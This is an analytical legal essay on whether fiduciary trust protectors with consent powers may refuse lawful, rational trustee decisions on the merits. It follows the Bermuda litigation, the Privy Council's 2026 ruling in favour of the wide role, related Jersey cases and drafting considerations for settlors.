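Some of the first commentators were cautious too. Writing in April 2021, Pizzuti-Davidson welcomed the decision as a clarification but doubted that it would settle the question. Kawaley ruled the opposite way five months later.

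The complaint is weaker against the Jersey decision, where each side had a real interest in winning. The grandchildren disliked a division of $42 million and might have undone it if they had succeeded on the protector's role. But Gloster noted that the main part of the judgment gives their counsel's conclusion without any of his arguments for it, and that no further argument followed when Kawaley's ruling came to light. Sir Michael acknowledged that Kawaley had heard much more detailed argument, but he had read Kawaley's long judgment in favour of the narrow role and answered its main points. Briggs and Richards attached more significance to Sir Michael's decision than to the earlier cases on which the Bermuda Court of Appeal had relied, because he had decided the point directly and after argument.

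Briggs and Richards list six articles on the question, five of which support the wide role. Robert Christie, who had represented Rysaffe, wrote one of the five. Mark Renouf, who had represented the grandchildren, wrote the sixth with a co-author. The other four all support the wide role, though most of the writers were practitioners discussing a live dispute.

Gloster also found a Jersey decision that she thought supported the narrower role. In the *B Trust* case of 2020, a trustee wanted to pay £50,000 to a beneficiary but had confidential information that it could not safely give the protectors. The court examined the information, said it had "no doubt" that the protectors would have approved the payment if they had seen it, and dispensed with their consent. Gloster took this to mean that fiduciary protectors have no wider discretion to refuse a proper payment. But the court was predicting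 how these protectors would have responded to convincing evidence for a modest payment. Protectors who are free to refuse can still be very likely to agree, so the case is compatible with either role.

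## How did the Privy Council read the consent clause in 2026?

The Bermudian case began with a plan to divide a family fortune. A businessman whom the courts call Mr X founded what is now a large, publicly quoted company. From the 1950s onwards, he and his relatives set up discretionary trusts, which together own other investments and a large block of the company's shares. The litigation concerned 73 of these trusts, with assets of several billion pounds. By Gloster's count, English law governs 51 of them, Bermudian law 21 and Jersey law one. The main beneficiaries are the families of Mr X's son and daughter.

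### The plan and the protectors' objections

The trustees added the protector clauses in 1994 and 1995 under Operation Protector, and the 18 later trusts date from 1997 to 2003. According to an account that Gloster appends to her judgment, the first directors of the Jersey protector companies included lawyers, accountants and a former merchant banker, and the family wanted only people "in whom they have complete trust". The purpose of the vetoes, according to the planning papers, was to bring "stability, continuity and coherence" to the family's long-term planning for the company's shares.

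The daughter's branch relied on these papers as evidence for the wide role. Kawaley thought a small part of them was admissible but found that it favoured neither side, because protectors could bring stability by performing either role consistently. Gloster excluded all the papers, and the Privy Council did not rely on them either.

In 2017 the trustees produced proposals for the trusts' future. The final version would divide the property of all the trusts between the two branches, starting from two thirds for the son's family and one third for the daughter's. In January 2018 the protectors' own counsel told them that their task was "a fair and impartial review of the Trustees' decisions", similar to a court's. By 2020, however, the protectors assumed they could judge the merits for themselves. In June the trustees asked Kawaley to bless the plan in principle. In August the protectors warned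 that they would probably refuse consent to any division, and that even if they accepted one, they would object to the two-to-one starting point.

Briggs and Richards (2026), in *A and 6 others v C and 13 others*, list three reservations that the protectors gave:

1. It was unclear whether the trustees intended the division to be revocable.
2. The company's shares might lose value if the shareholders could not agree to coordinate their votes and to give one another first refusal before selling to outsiders.
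3. The division was unfair as between the beneficiaries.

The choice between the two roles mattered most for the complaint of unfairness, because protectors with the narrow role could not refuse a rational division just because it was unequal. Kawaley held on 23 October 2020 that the unequal division was rational, although he said it was easy to understand why the daughter's branch thought it inequitable. He approved the plan in principle, and the trustees undertook not to spend significant sums on the details until the court had decided what the protectors could do.

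### Three judgments

The son's branch argued for the narrow role and the daughter's branch for the wide one. The trustees and protectors were formally neutral. Kawaley wrote that the case for the narrow role at first seemed "too clever by half", but that he gradually found its logic almost irresistible. He accepted that the consent clause, read literally, suggested a veto, but he read it more narrowly in light of other parts of the deed, textbook descriptions of protectors and the practical consequences. He ruled for the son's branch in September 2021, and the Court of Appeal unanimously upheld his decision in February 2023. Gloster, who gave the main judgment, relied above all on the separate functions of trustees and protectors.

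The daughter's branch then appealed to the Privy Council. Five judges, known collectively as the Board, heard the appeal in private over two days in November 2025 to protect children among the beneficiaries and keep market-sensitive information about the company confidential. But they published their judgment, on 19 March 2026, because the question affects offshore trusts generally. They unanimously reversed the Bermuda courts and held that the protectors have the wide role.

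### What limits did the deed impose?

The protector clauses in the 73 trusts are so similar that the parties asked the Board to interpret a single deed for all of them. They chose a settlement that Mr X's sister made in March 1951, to which its trustees added the protector clauses in 1994. It made no difference that the trustees had written the clauses, because they were using a power that the sister had delegated to them and so were in effect acting as the settlor. Nobody suggested that the same clause meant different things in different trusts.

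Judges keep closer to the wording of a trust deed than to that of many contracts. Specialist lawyers draft the deed, usually without the hurried bargaining that leaves points unsettled in a commercial agreement. It has to last for decades, and the beneficiaries, who did not sign it, may be unable to find out the circumstances in which it was made. A court can still consider the deed's purpose and the practical results of each reading. But as Briggs and Richards explain, a judge who wants to restrict a clause's scope must find a basis for doing so in the deed's terms.

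Briggs and Richards said the right question was "what if any constraints did the trust instrument actually impose", with the instrument read in context and in light of the general law. The settlor had given the protectors precisely defined powers without explaining how to use them. Briggs and Richards therefore rejected the approach of the Bermuda courts, which had treated the case as a choice between two roles. Kawaley and Gloster had both thought that protectors normally supervise trustees, and that a settlor who wanted them to do more would have used clearer words.

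This changes which side has to find support in the deed. Suppose Helen's deed says only that the trustee needs David's consent before it pays out capital. If a judge asks which of two roles Helen chose for David, both sides will have trouble finding support in the deed. If the judge instead asks what limits she placed on his choice, only the side claiming a limit has that problem.

The Board may appear to have settled the argument in favour of the wide role by rephrasing the question. A judge could equally well start by asking what powers the deed gave the protectors, and then require clear words for a power to block a proper decision. The Board therefore needed a reason to treat a consent clause as unrestricted until someone finds a restriction.

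### The landlord's consent

The Privy Council based its reading on the ordinary effect of requiring someone's consent. Many leases require the tenant to get the landlord's consent before transferring the lease, subletting, making improvements or keeping a pet. The landlord is generally free to refuse unless a statute or the lease limits that freedom. Briggs and Richards cite three English cases from the 1980s in support. In their view, a consent requirement places no constraint on the person whose consent is needed, "save perhaps an obligation of good faith".

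The obvious objection to the comparison with a landlord is that a landlord may act in his own interest, unlike a fiduciary protector. Gloster had already rejected the comparison with the divorced wife in *Re Forster's Settlement* for much the same reason.

But the landlord comparison only needs to show that the word "consent" does not itself include a test of reasonableness. If it did, leases would not need a separate clause forbidding unreasonable refusals. The comparison can't show that a protector is as free as a landlord to refuse consent, and the Board did not use it for that. The Board went on to ask what limits a protector accepts by becoming a fiduciary.

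Counsel for the daughter's branch had offered the Court of Appeal a closer comparison, the 1921 English case *Re Dilke*, in which the people who had to consent were fiduciaries. Sir Charles Dilke could choose who would receive the capital of a settlement, but only with the trustees' consent. The court held that the trustees did not have to approve of the people he chose, and Gloster thought this weakly supported the narrow role. The case is poor evidence for either side, because three of the four trustees had already consented and the judges did not need to decide when the trustees could have refused.

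The earlier cases on protectors did not help much more. Gloster had found some support for the narrow role in decisions from the Isle of Man, Jersey and Bermuda, but the Board pointed out that nobody had argued about the two roles in any of them. It also thought some of the judges' remarks fitted the wide role better. In *Rawcliffe v Steele*, the Isle of Man case, one judge described a protector as "entitled to consent or refuse his consent" to each person whom the trustee proposed to benefit. With so little guidance from the cases, the Board was largely free to decide from the deed and general principles.

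### The limits that come with being a fiduciary

Neither a fiduciary's duty of loyalty nor a professional's duty of care requires a protector to accept the trustee's opinion of what is good for the beneficiaries, even if a fiduciary's constraints are "formidable", as Briggs and Richards call them. The trustees are paid professional fiduciaries too, and nobody doubts that they have wide discretion.

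The Board held that a fiduciary's duties depend on the job he has agreed to do. If that job includes judging the merits of a proposal to pay some beneficiaries and not others, the law gives him the authority to do so. The son's branch had argued that protectors' fiduciary duties confine them to the narrow role, partly because they owe those duties to the beneficiaries as a whole and so cannot judge such proposals. But the branch also accepted that a settlor could expressly give protectors the wide role in a discretionary trust, which would be impossible if their duties ruled that role out.

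This reasoning removes an obstacle to the wide role but doesn't prove that the protectors have it. Gloster had made a fair point that being a fiduciary does not give a protector a discretion parallel to the trustee's. The Board found the protectors' freedom to refuse in the consent clause, and the limits on that freedom in their fiduciary position.

### Why the Board treated the silence as deliberate

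The deed contains no test for giving or refusing consent, and the Board was reluctant to see this as an oversight. It relied on Lord Hoffmann's remark, in a 2009 Privy Council case from Belize, about documents that do not provide for some event: "The most usual inference in such a case is that nothing is to happen." Similar statements by English judges go back to 1844. The Board added that a settlor may decide, after taking advice, to trust a fiduciary's good sense "rather than shackling them with a set of rules".

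The settlors of the Bermudian trusts had professional drafters, and the law assumes they knew what duties a fiduciary undertakes. Since they added no other restriction, Briggs and Richards inferred they intended none. Any gap in the deed "must be taken to have been a deliberate gap".

This may be historically wrong. A tax expert told Kawaley that in the mid-1990s there was no clear view of how much discretion such clauses gave. According to a 2010 article that Kawaley quotes, settlors expect a protector to monitor trustees much as a court would, so counsel for the daughter's branch went too far in claiming that no textbook or article had mentioned the narrow role before 2020. Still, it is quite possible that nobody involved in Operation Protector considered the question.

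The Board's conclusion does not depend on whether the drafters considered both possible roles for the protector, exercising fresh judgment or only checking the trustee's decision for rationality. A court asks what a reasonable reader with the relevant background would understand the deed to mean, not what the drafters privately thought. That reader would find a requirement of consent and no test for refusing it. If the drafters never considered the two roles, they did not intend the narrow one.

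### The disputed parts of the deed

The Board reached a provisional answer from the consent clause, then checked it against the rest of the deed. It found three provisions that significantly supported the wide role and nothing that supported the narrow one. The Bermuda courts had read two of those three provisions the opposite way.

**The power to waive consent.** The protectors may give up any or all of their powers, temporarily or permanently. They may also waive the need for consent to one or more decisions, before or after the trustees have decided. Kawaley took this as a sign that the protectors' role was ancillary to the trustees'. Gloster agreed that it suggested a less extensive and less important role. Briggs and Richards found it hard to understand why a settlor would appoint someone to check legality and then let him abandon the task at will. Counsel for the son's branch suggested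 that waiver might be useful in an emergency, or when the trustees repeated something the protectors had already approved. The Board was not persuaded, and noted that neither example explained why the protectors could give up their powers permanently.

The Board's reading is better, but the clause is not decisive. At one point counsel for the daughter's branch himself called the power neutral, because the trustees could give up their powers too. It would also be a little strange to let protectors abandon an important judgment about the family's welfare. But it is more natural to let someone give up a right to choose than a duty to prevent breaches of trust. Gloster's point about importance doesn't refute this, since even a minor role can involve a free choice.

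**Protectors who disagree.** If a trust has more than one protector, they must decide unanimously. If they cannot agree whether to consent, the trustees may act without their consent after consulting each protector and taking their different views into account. Kawaley thought this was even stronger evidence than the waiver power that the protectors' role was ancillary. Gloster agreed that it supported the narrow role, and said the trustees would have to consider the protectors' views anyway.

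Briggs and Richards found that the rule made little sense if the protectors only checked legality. Suppose a trust has two protectors and the trustees want to pay £1 million to a cousin. One protector believes that the cousin is not a beneficiary, so the payment would be a breach of trust. The other disagrees. Under the rule, the trustees can hear them both and then pay the cousin. The Board would at least have expected the deed to require legal advice first. But if the protectors disagree only about whether the payment is wise, letting the trustees hear both opinions and decide makes sense.

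The clause does not make an unlawful payment lawful, and the other beneficiaries could still sue the trustees. But a legality check would be of little use if it lapsed just when one protector had spotted a breach of trust. Kawaley accepted that the duty to consult showed that protectors could form views on the merits, but said that protectors with the narrow role could also do so and pass their views on. That explains why the trustees must listen, but not why they may proceed when a protector believes they are acting illegally. This clause is therefore probably the best evidence in the deed for the wide role.

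The trustees need consent only to pay out capital and to deal with or vote "Specified Securities", which are shares in the family's company and anything else the protectors designate. Briggs and Richards regarded these as particularly important decisions, on which a settlor might well want a second opinion about the merits. If the protectors were there to prevent breaches of trust, the two judges would expect the deed to require consent for more decisions, or for everything the trustees did, since any breach would concern a settlor.

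This argument is less convincing. Checking costs money, so a settlor could sensibly limit even a legality check to the decisions that could do the most damage. Gloster also made the good point that the protectors' power to add investments to the list shows which decisions they supervise, but not how they should supervise them.

The requirement for consent to share votes is better evidence. All sides agreed that the trusts' shares carried more influence if the trustees voted them together. A reasonable shareholder could vote either way on many company resolutions. If one trust proposed to vote for such a resolution and another against it, a protector who only checked reasonableness would have to approve both votes, so he could not keep the trusts voting together. Kawaley thought that protectors could provide coherence under either role if they applied it consistently, but he did not explain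 how they would do so in a case like this.

Many of the trustees' powers are expressly discretionary, and the protectors have "sole and absolute discretion" to decide whether there is an emergency that justifies replacing a trustee. The consent clauses do not use the word "discretion". The son's branch argued that the drafters mentioned discretion when they wanted to confer it, and Kawaley gave some weight to the lack of special words. He contrasted the clauses with a trust deed in a recent Cayman Islands case, which gave the protector an "absolute and uncontrolled power".

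The Board replied that the drafters often left the word out of powers that were plainly discretionary, such as the trustees' power to exclude people from benefit and the protectors' powers to waive consent and to add investments to the list. The consent clauses also have no obvious place to mention the protectors' discretion, because they are written as prohibitions on what the trustees may do without consent, and the protectors' power follows from those prohibitions.

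The trustees have indemnities, but most of the deeds give the protectors none, and Kawaley counted this in favour of the narrow role. Gloster thought it "perhaps slightly supportive" of that role at best. By the time the case reached the Privy Council, the son's branch no longer relied on this point, and the Board said it was of no assistance.

The point was weak from the start. The 18 later trusts do protect their protectors against liability for anything except "wilful fraud or wrongdoing", but their consent clauses are substantially the same as those in the older trusts. On Kawaley's reasoning, identical wording would point towards different roles depending on the date of the trust, a result nobody had argued for.

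The title "protector" was also in dispute. Sir Christopher Clarke, the President of the Court of Appeal, thought it more naturally described someone who guards the beneficiaries against a breach of trust. The Board did not find the title helpful, because a person can protect a family from lawful decisions that stray too far from what the family expected, as well as from unlawful ones.

Briggs and Richards added that a settlor would normally appoint responsible trustees who could be relied on to take legal advice, so it was unclear why he would want a protector merely to check that they acted lawfully. This view of trustees seems too optimistic, since trustees do overlook conflicts of interest and fail to take tax advice. The Board also considered the cost of the wide role and the risk of deadlock, but did not think either justified a narrower reading. It concluded that the terms of the deed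 and the broader considerations "overwhelmingly" favoured the wide role.

That puts it too strongly, because four experienced judges in Bermuda had read the same deed and reached the opposite conclusion, and some of its clauses fit either role. But the disagreement rule and the provisions about share votes favour the wide role, and no clause clearly favours the narrow one, which was enough given the Board's starting point.

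### Could a court imply the narrow role?

The son's branch also argued that, even if the deed's words did not limit the protectors to a check, the court could imply a term that did. Judges imply terms in two ways. They may add a term to a particular document because the document would not work without it, or because the term is so obvious that nobody needed to write it down. To test for obviousness, lawyers imagine an officious bystander suggesting the term while the document is being drawn up, and ask whether everyone would reply "of course". Judges also imply some terms into all relationships of a certain kind, unless the document excludes them. A bank's duty of confidentiality to its customer is one such term.

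Gloster would have been willing to imply a term of this kind. She saw little difference between doing so and recognising the narrow role as a rule of trust law. The Board held that the relationship was not settled enough for a court to imply such a term. The law attaches particular duties to being a trustee, but a court cannot tell how someone should use a veto just because he was given one and called a "protector". The protectors' fiduciary and professional duties did not establish this either, for the reasons the Board had already given.

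The Board said that an argument for implying a term specific to these trusts was "doomed to failure". The narrow role might make deadlock less likely, but the trusts can work without it. The term was also not too obvious to mention, since experienced judges had disagreed about it. The Board also doubted that anyone could say what the term would have been. The trustees' own summons illustrates the difficulty, because in it they offered the court two roles and then invited it to find "some other".

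The Board did not have to imply the wide role, which would have been just as hard to do given the disagreement among judges. On its reading, the protectors could refuse because the deed required their consent, and only the supposed duty to agree to every rational proposal needed an extra term. In the Court of Appeal, the daughter's branch had accepted that some duties must accompany the power, including duties to act rationally and in good faith. The term that the son's branch wanted would have removed the protector's choice, while these duties only regulate how the protector makes it.

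### What the Board decided

The ruling concerns deeds that require trustees to get the consent of fiduciary protectors for specified decisions but do not explain how the protectors should decide. Under such a deed, the protectors have the wide role unless something else in the deed restricts them. The wording of the consent clause is standard, so the ruling matters for many trusts besides this family's.

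The Board also relied on clauses that other deeds may not contain. A deed with no waiver power and no rule for disagreeing protectors would offer less support for the wide role. The result would probably be the same, because the Board had found nothing in the consent clause or the protectors' fiduciary duties that confined them to the narrow role before it turned to those other clauses. The result would be different if a deed expressly told the protector to approve any reasonable decision. It might also be different if a deed limited the office to specialist trust lawyers, since the Board treated the lack of such a restriction as support for the wide role.

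The judgment does not settle whether the two-to-one division is fair, or whether the protectors' three reservations justify a refusal. Kawaley had approved only the preliminary proposals, and the trustees still planned to return to court with detailed ones. The trustees now need the consent of the protectors, who may refuse because they think the division unfair, even if a court would bless it.

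## What is the best case for limiting a protector to a check?

Four judges in Bermuda accepted the narrow role before the Privy Council rejected it, and a settlor can still choose it by saying so in the deed. The judges' reasons are therefore still useful to someone drafting a trust, even where the Privy Council was right to reject them. An argument may fail to show what a silent clause means but still give a settlor good reason to write the narrow role into a new one.

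### Who makes the decision?

The argument on which Gloster relied most has three steps:

1. The deed gives the trustee, and nobody else, the power to pay capital to the beneficiaries.
2. Someone who can block any payment he dislikes in effect decides whether to pay, whom to pay and how much.
3. A clause that merely requires consent does not take that decision away from the trustee.

On this argument, the protector cannot be free to refuse on the merits. Gloster illustrates the second step with two beneficiaries, M and N. The trustees want to pay capital to M. The protectors think N should receive something as well, and the trustees disagree. All of these views are rational. The protectors refuse consent, so M gets nothing. In Gloster's view, the protectors have then decided that there should be no payment at all. Sir Christopher Clarke, who agreed with her, thought a protector who could do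 this would in effect be another trustee "whose word is determinative".

But the protectors in this example haven't got what they wanted either. They wanted the trustees to pay both M and N, and they can't pay N themselves. Counsel for the son's branch, in the argument Kawaley reproduces, complained that a stalemate preserves a position that neither trustee nor protector thinks best for the beneficiaries. That is a fair objection to a veto, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that the protector has become the real decision-maker.

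The argument also covers too many cases. Counsel for the daughter's branch pointed out that trustees commonly need the consent of the settlor, or of a beneficiary who receives the income for life, before they pay out capital. Nobody thinks these people must agree to every rational payment. Gloster replied that a beneficiary with such a power holds it for his own benefit. This explains why he is allowed to use it selfishly, but his veto restricts the trustee just as much as a protector's would. If the trustee is still the decision-maker when a beneficiary holds the veto, it is hard to see why that should change when a protector holds it.

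The second step is more convincing as a point about bargaining. Counsel for the son's branch said that a protector with the wide role would hold "the whip hand", since he could refuse to let M have anything until the trustees offered N something too. But Briggs and Richards say the law doesn't let protectors use a veto to push their views on matters for which the trustees have not sought consent. A protector who thinks the payment to M is good, but holds it up to get money for N, probably breaks that rule. He may still refuse if he honestly believes that paying M alone would be unfair. The trustees may find it hard to tell which is happening, so a settlor who doesn't want them to bargain over payments has a good reason to write a narrow clause.

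The son's branch went further, arguing that the trustees, who had added most of the protector clauses themselves, could not validly have bound themselves to someone else's discretion. WTLR's *Re X Trusts* (2022), a summary of the first-instance judgment, records that Kawaley would have rejected this argument even if he had chosen the wide role. In any case, the argument could not apply to a settlor who includes a protector from the start.

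### The young woman's university fees

In Gloster's other example, the trustees want to use capital to pay for a young woman's education. The settlor vehemently believes that university would be a waste of time for her and that she should receive no capital until she marries. The young woman has behaved irresponsibly in the past, so Gloster assumes that refusing the money could be rational and proper. But the trustees have considered the settlor's views and her conduct, and they are confident enough that she now means to get a degree. Gloster finds it "very surprising" that the protectors could stop them.

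Many readers will share her surprise, perhaps mainly because the settlor's opinion is so unattractive. In Sir Michael Birt's example, a young grandchild asks for a large sum. As with the university fees, the trustee has rationally agreed to pay, and the protector has rational grounds for thinking the payment a mistake. Many people would side with the trustees over the university fees but with the protector over the large sum. Their reactions depend on which decision they think is better for the young person, so they give little guidance on what a consent clause means.

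A protector with the wide role could not refuse consent to the fees just because the settlor disapproved. This limit protects the young woman from a protector who obeys the settlor, but not from one who honestly misjudges her.

The example is more useful to someone drafting a deed, because it shows the harm a mistaken refusal can do. If the protector wrongly refuses consent, the young woman may lose her place at university, whereas a mistaken payment by the trustees loses the trust the fees. With a very large gift to an immature heir, the greater danger is that the heir wastes the money, because the trustees can reconsider a refused gift in a few years. A settlor could sensibly give the protector the narrow role for school fees and medical bills, and the wide role for large gifts.

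### Does the wide role waste time and money?

A protector who must form his own view may repeat much of the trustee's work. Sir Christopher Clarke thought that in some cases this would produce "duplication, delay, cost and conflict". The Board replied that nobody had produced evidence of how the wide role works in practice. That is a good answer when a court is interpreting a deed, because the court should not restrict the ordinary meaning of "consent" to avoid problems that nobody has measured. But a settlor can choose to avoid those problems without proving how large they are, and he can ask the proposed trustee and protector for an estimate.

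Some of the waste depends on when the protector gets involved. The trustees told Kawaley they feared duplication if the protectors stayed out of the early discussions, as they had before, and started their own enquiries only after the trustees had finished. Counsel for the son's branch himself said it was not sensible for trustees to leave protectors out until it was too late. Even Kawaley, according to WTLR, did not think the wide role would have had an unacceptable effect on the running of the trusts.

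The cost argument is strongest for decisions that are frequent or urgent. The trustees expected to consider "particularly frequently" whether to use the powers that required consent, sometimes at short notice when the company's shares were involved. In such a trust, a narrow clause for routine decisions might save a lot of money.

### How can anyone tell a proper refusal from an improper one?

Gloster thought there had to be "a clear red line" between the refusals a protector is free to make and those a trustee can challenge in court. The narrow role provides one, because the trustee and the protector apply the same test. Gloster feared that the wide role would leave no such line, so a court would have to decide the matter on the evidence.

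But the law sets no clearer limits on the trustee's own choices. Judges supervise trustees even though nobody can say in advance whether the trustee should pay M, N or neither. They can apply the same tests of good faith, proper purpose and rationality to a protector's refusal. A protector who refuses M's payment because he dislikes M's husband, or because he wants a higher fee, acts improperly even under the wide role.

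The criticism is stronger against Sir Michael's version of the wide role, in which a protector should often consent to payments he would not have chosen. Counsel for the son's branch objected that Sir Michael had not explained when a protector must consent to such payments. Briggs and Richards quote Sir Michael's account but do not derive a test from it.

Even so, the narrow role is more predictable. Once a judge finds the trustee's decision proper and reasonable, the protector has no ground for refusing. Under the wide role, the judge may find both the payment and the refusal reasonable, which leaves the trustee still without consent. The narrow role also simplifies the protector's position, because he can tell a disappointed relative that he had no choice. For a settlor who fears a long family dispute more than an unwise payment, this is probably the best reason to write a narrow clause.

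### Do a protector's duties rule out the wide role?

Counsel for the son's branch also argued that the narrow role follows from the protectors' position as fiduciaries. He said their job is to protect the beneficiaries' rights. The beneficiaries of a discretionary trust have no right to any particular payment, only a right to have the trustees act lawfully. So once the trustees have acted lawfully, the protectors have nothing left to protect. He argued that protectors who do more either give the beneficiaries something beyond their rights or enforce the wishes of the settlor, to whom they owe no duty.

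Briggs and Richards thought it "blinkered" to consider only the beneficiaries' rights against the trustees. If a settlor arranges for trustees and protectors to work together, the beneficiaries' rights and expectations come from the whole arrangement.

The argument also confuses a beneficiary's rights with her interests. M has no right to have the trustees pay for a medical degree, but they may pay for it because it would be good for her. If trustees may promote interests that M could not enforce in court, being a fiduciary does not prevent a protector from considering those interests too. The argument also gives a settlor no reason to prefer the narrow role, because what the beneficiaries can expect from a protector depends on the settlor's deed.

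Counsel's other argument concerned gifts to one beneficiary, which normally leave less for everyone else. Trustees can make such gifts because the deed gives them what counsel called "authority to discriminate". He said that protectors have no such authority and owe their duties to the beneficiaries as a whole, so they can ask only whether the trustees gave everyone proper consideration, not whether the gift is a good idea.

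Briggs and Richards replied that this argument was either circular or too broad. Protectors lack authority to judge a gift to M only if their role is already narrow, and nobody disputed that a settlor could give them a wider one.

The argument does identify a mistake a protector might make. Counsel for the daughter's branch gave Kawaley a hypothetical example of a proper refusal, in which the protectors rejected a payment to one beneficiary because they thought it would damage the beneficiaries "as a class, taking them as a whole". A protector who refused every payment that left the others worse off would stop most of what a discretionary trust is for. A settlor can prevent this without adopting the narrow role, by stating in the deed that the protector may approve a gift that benefits only one person.

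### What use is a protector who only checks?

Sir Michael and others argued that a protector with the narrow role would be almost redundant. The son's branch's answer to this is the most attractive part of its case. Without a protector, a beneficiary who suspects the trustee of making a careless payment may have to sue afterwards, when the damage may already be done. A protector sees the proposal beforehand and can withhold consent until the trustee corrects the mistake. He can also act as what counsel called a "communications bridge" between the family and the offshore company. The trustees benefit too, because they can test an important decision on someone else before committing themselves, and may feel less need to go to court.

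These tasks make the narrow role useful, but a protector with the wide role performs them too. Their usefulness is therefore no reason to think that the settlor intended the narrow role when the clause doesn't specify one.

Gloster quotes Kawaley's suggestion that the narrow role's efficiency might largely explain why so few cases about consent powers had reached the courts. That is possible, but cases might also be few because protectors with the wide role very rarely refuse, or because trustees change their plans privately when a protector objects, as they did in the Jersey case.

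The argument is much stronger as a reason to draft a narrow clause. Suppose Helen has chosen an experienced trust company and trusts its judgment about money more than that of any friend or relative. She may still worry that a busy employee will overlook a tax charge or pay someone who isn't a beneficiary. A narrow clause lets the protector catch such a mistake in time to stop it, without letting the protector decide how generous to be to her grandchildren. She might then do better to appoint a trust lawyer than her friend David.

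### The older cases

The judges in the earlier cases had not been asked to choose between the two roles, so both sides could find support in their remarks. In *Rawcliffe v Steele*, the Isle of Man case, the court decided that it could appoint a protector for a trust that could not function without one. One of the judges, Acting Deemster Hegarty, wrote that the protector's essential role was to ensure that everyone complied with "both the letter and the spirit of the settlement". He added that a protector could make sure that the trustees had investigated properly before they chose whom to benefit.

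Gloster read this as a description of supervision, because the judge did not suggest that a protector could simply disagree with the trustees' choice. She also relied on the court's view that, in an extreme case, it could give or refuse consent itself. Briggs and Richards replied that the judge was discussing whether the power was fiduciary, not how far it extended. Gloster's reading of the passage about investigation is reasonable, but the "spirit" of a settlement suggests more than legality. Her point about the court giving or refusing consent is weak, because courts sometimes exercise a trustee's discretion too, and nobody infers that trustees have no real choice.

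In *Re an Application for Information about a Trust*, the Bermudian case about a protector who refused to let another beneficiary see the accounts, the court said that requiring his consent did not transfer the trustees' discretion to him. *It's a watchdog's life* (2021), a note by the law firm HSF Kramer, reports that Kawaley thought this case appreciably strengthened the argument for the narrow role. Gloster drew limited support from it. But the court also said that the protector was "bound by the same constraints as are the trustees". Trustees have a discretion, so Briggs and Richards thought the judgment fitted the wide role better.

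The case probably helps neither side much, because the beneficiary was entitled to the accounts under the general law. The court held that the protector could not lawfully refuse to release information if the settlor must have meant the beneficiary to have it. A payment of capital is different, since no beneficiary of a discretionary trust is entitled to one.

Counsel for the daughter's branch relied on two cases about trustees whose consent someone else needed. Counsel argued that the trustees in one of them, *Re Dilke*, had a wide discretion, while Gloster drew weak support for the narrow role from the same case. But Sir Charles Dilke was not of sound mind when the settlement was made, and one side argued that the trustees' job was to consider whether he was competent to choose who received the property. If so, their consent had a purpose that neither the narrow nor the wide role describes.

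The other case, *Commissioner of Estate and Succession Duties (Barbados) v Bowring*, was a tax appeal to the Privy Council. The question was whether a person who could revoke a settlement only with the trustees' consent was "competent to dispose" of the property for Barbadian estate duty. Massachusetts law governed the settlement, and the expert witnesses agreed that it gave the trustees complete discretion to refuse, provided they acted honestly and from a proper motive. The Privy Council held that no duty was payable. Gloster was right that evidence of Massachusetts law cannot settle what a Bermudian deed means, but the case shows that an arrangement can coherently give a fiduciary a free veto over someone else's decision. Briggs and Richards discuss neither case.

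### Textbooks and articles

Kawaley also relied on textbooks, where he found "a slight, but clear, lead" for the narrow role, according to HSF Kramer. The daughter's branch challenged this on appeal, but Gloster declined to count opinions. She said that the commentaries supported both roles, that none was authoritative and that they merely repeated arguments already before the court.

By 2026 the balance of commentary was different. Briggs and Richards found that three leading works, *Lewin on Trusts*, *Underhill and Hayton* and *The International Trust*, did not discuss the choice between the roles. The 2025 edition of *Snell's Equity* and most of the articles they listed, including Cooper's, preferred the wide role. Their survey differs from Kawaley's partly because he drew on general descriptions of protectors as watchdogs whose powers were subsidiary to the trustees', while the Board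 considered only whether an author had addressed the two roles directly. A writer who calls a protector a watchdog may not have considered whether the protector can refuse a lawful payment.

Early comments on the Privy Council's ruling came from law firms, which welcomed the guidance. Mishcon de Reya's *Guardian or Governor?* (2026) summarises the Board's reasons without disputing them, and Heine and Korine (2026), in *Protectors*, write of "much-needed clarity". Trust lawyers can value a clear rule whichever role they would have chosen for the protector. Mishcon de Reya still recommend a well-drafted deed as the best way to avoid uncertainty about a protector's powers.

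## What must a protector do when asked for consent?

A protector with the wide role may refuse a proposal that is lawful and rational, but he cannot decide on a whim. No court has set out a complete procedure for making the decision. Most of the guidance comes from the Jersey ruling on the Piedmont and Riviera trusts, in which Sir Michael Birt described what a protector should know before he decides and how he may use his refusal. The Privy Council quoted much of that guidance in 2026. It did not say how far a protector should defer to a trustee whose proposal he thinks is good but not the best.

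### What the trustee has to tell the protector

Suppose the trustee asks Ruth, the protector in the earlier example, to consent to the £2 million gift to Tom. She needs more than a one-page request to judge it. Sir Michael held that a protector must have the documents and information he reasonably needs to carry out his duties. The trustee must supply any that it has, and a court can order it to do so. Sir Michael took this rule from a 2006 Jersey case about the information due to a new trustee.

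Mourant says a protector would normally start with the trust deed and any amendments, the documents appointing or removing trustees and protectors, and the letters of wishes. It adds that the protector may also need the accounts, investment records and minutes of the trustee's meetings. Ruth could learn from these how much the gift would leave for the rest of the family, and whether the trustee had discussed Tom's debts.

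In the Jersey case, the trustees asked Rysaffe, the protector, to consent to their November 2019 proposal but refused for about a year to explain it in detail, saying that trustees need not justify discretionary decisions. Sir Michael held that they were wrong to withhold their reasons. Trustees can usually refuse to give beneficiaries their reasons. According to Carey Olsen's *Protectors’ powers to consent to or veto trustee decisions* (2021), the aim is to avoid strife and hostile challenges to the trustee's reasoning. But a protector has his own duty to the beneficiaries, and he can decide better if he knows why the trustee wants to act.

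Rysaffe had good cause to ask for the trustees' reasons. It was concerned that the proposal departed from the settlor's wishes, which had changed over time. According to Campbell, a partner at the law firm Ogier, the first two letters of wishes for the Piedmont Trust asked the trustees to divide the fund into thirds after the father's death, one for the children of each son and one for any children of the daughter. The third letter, written after the father and daughter had fallen out, asked for two halves, one for each son's children. The only letter for the Riviera Trust was similar. Without the trustees' reasons, Rysaffe could not easily tell whether they had deliberately been more generous to the daughter's side or had misunderstood what the settlors wanted.

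In January 2021 the trustees sent detailed reasons with a different proposal, and Rysaffe consented. Because the trustees had also changed the proposal, nobody can know whether an explanation alone would have been enough in 2019.

### Making the decision

Ruth next has to consider whether anyone needs to take advice. If the trustee has already consulted a competent tax adviser, she can probably rely on that work, but she should notice if it has consulted nobody. Rysaffe seems to have been too relaxed about this. It consented in early 2021 although the trustees had no up-to-date tax advice on the division. They had planned to deal with each beneficiary's tax position later, but the court would not approve the percentages without that advice. Once the trustees had received it and kept to their decision, Rysaffe consented again (WTLR, 2022). A protector should reconsider his consent in this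 way whenever an important fact emerges before the trustee acts.

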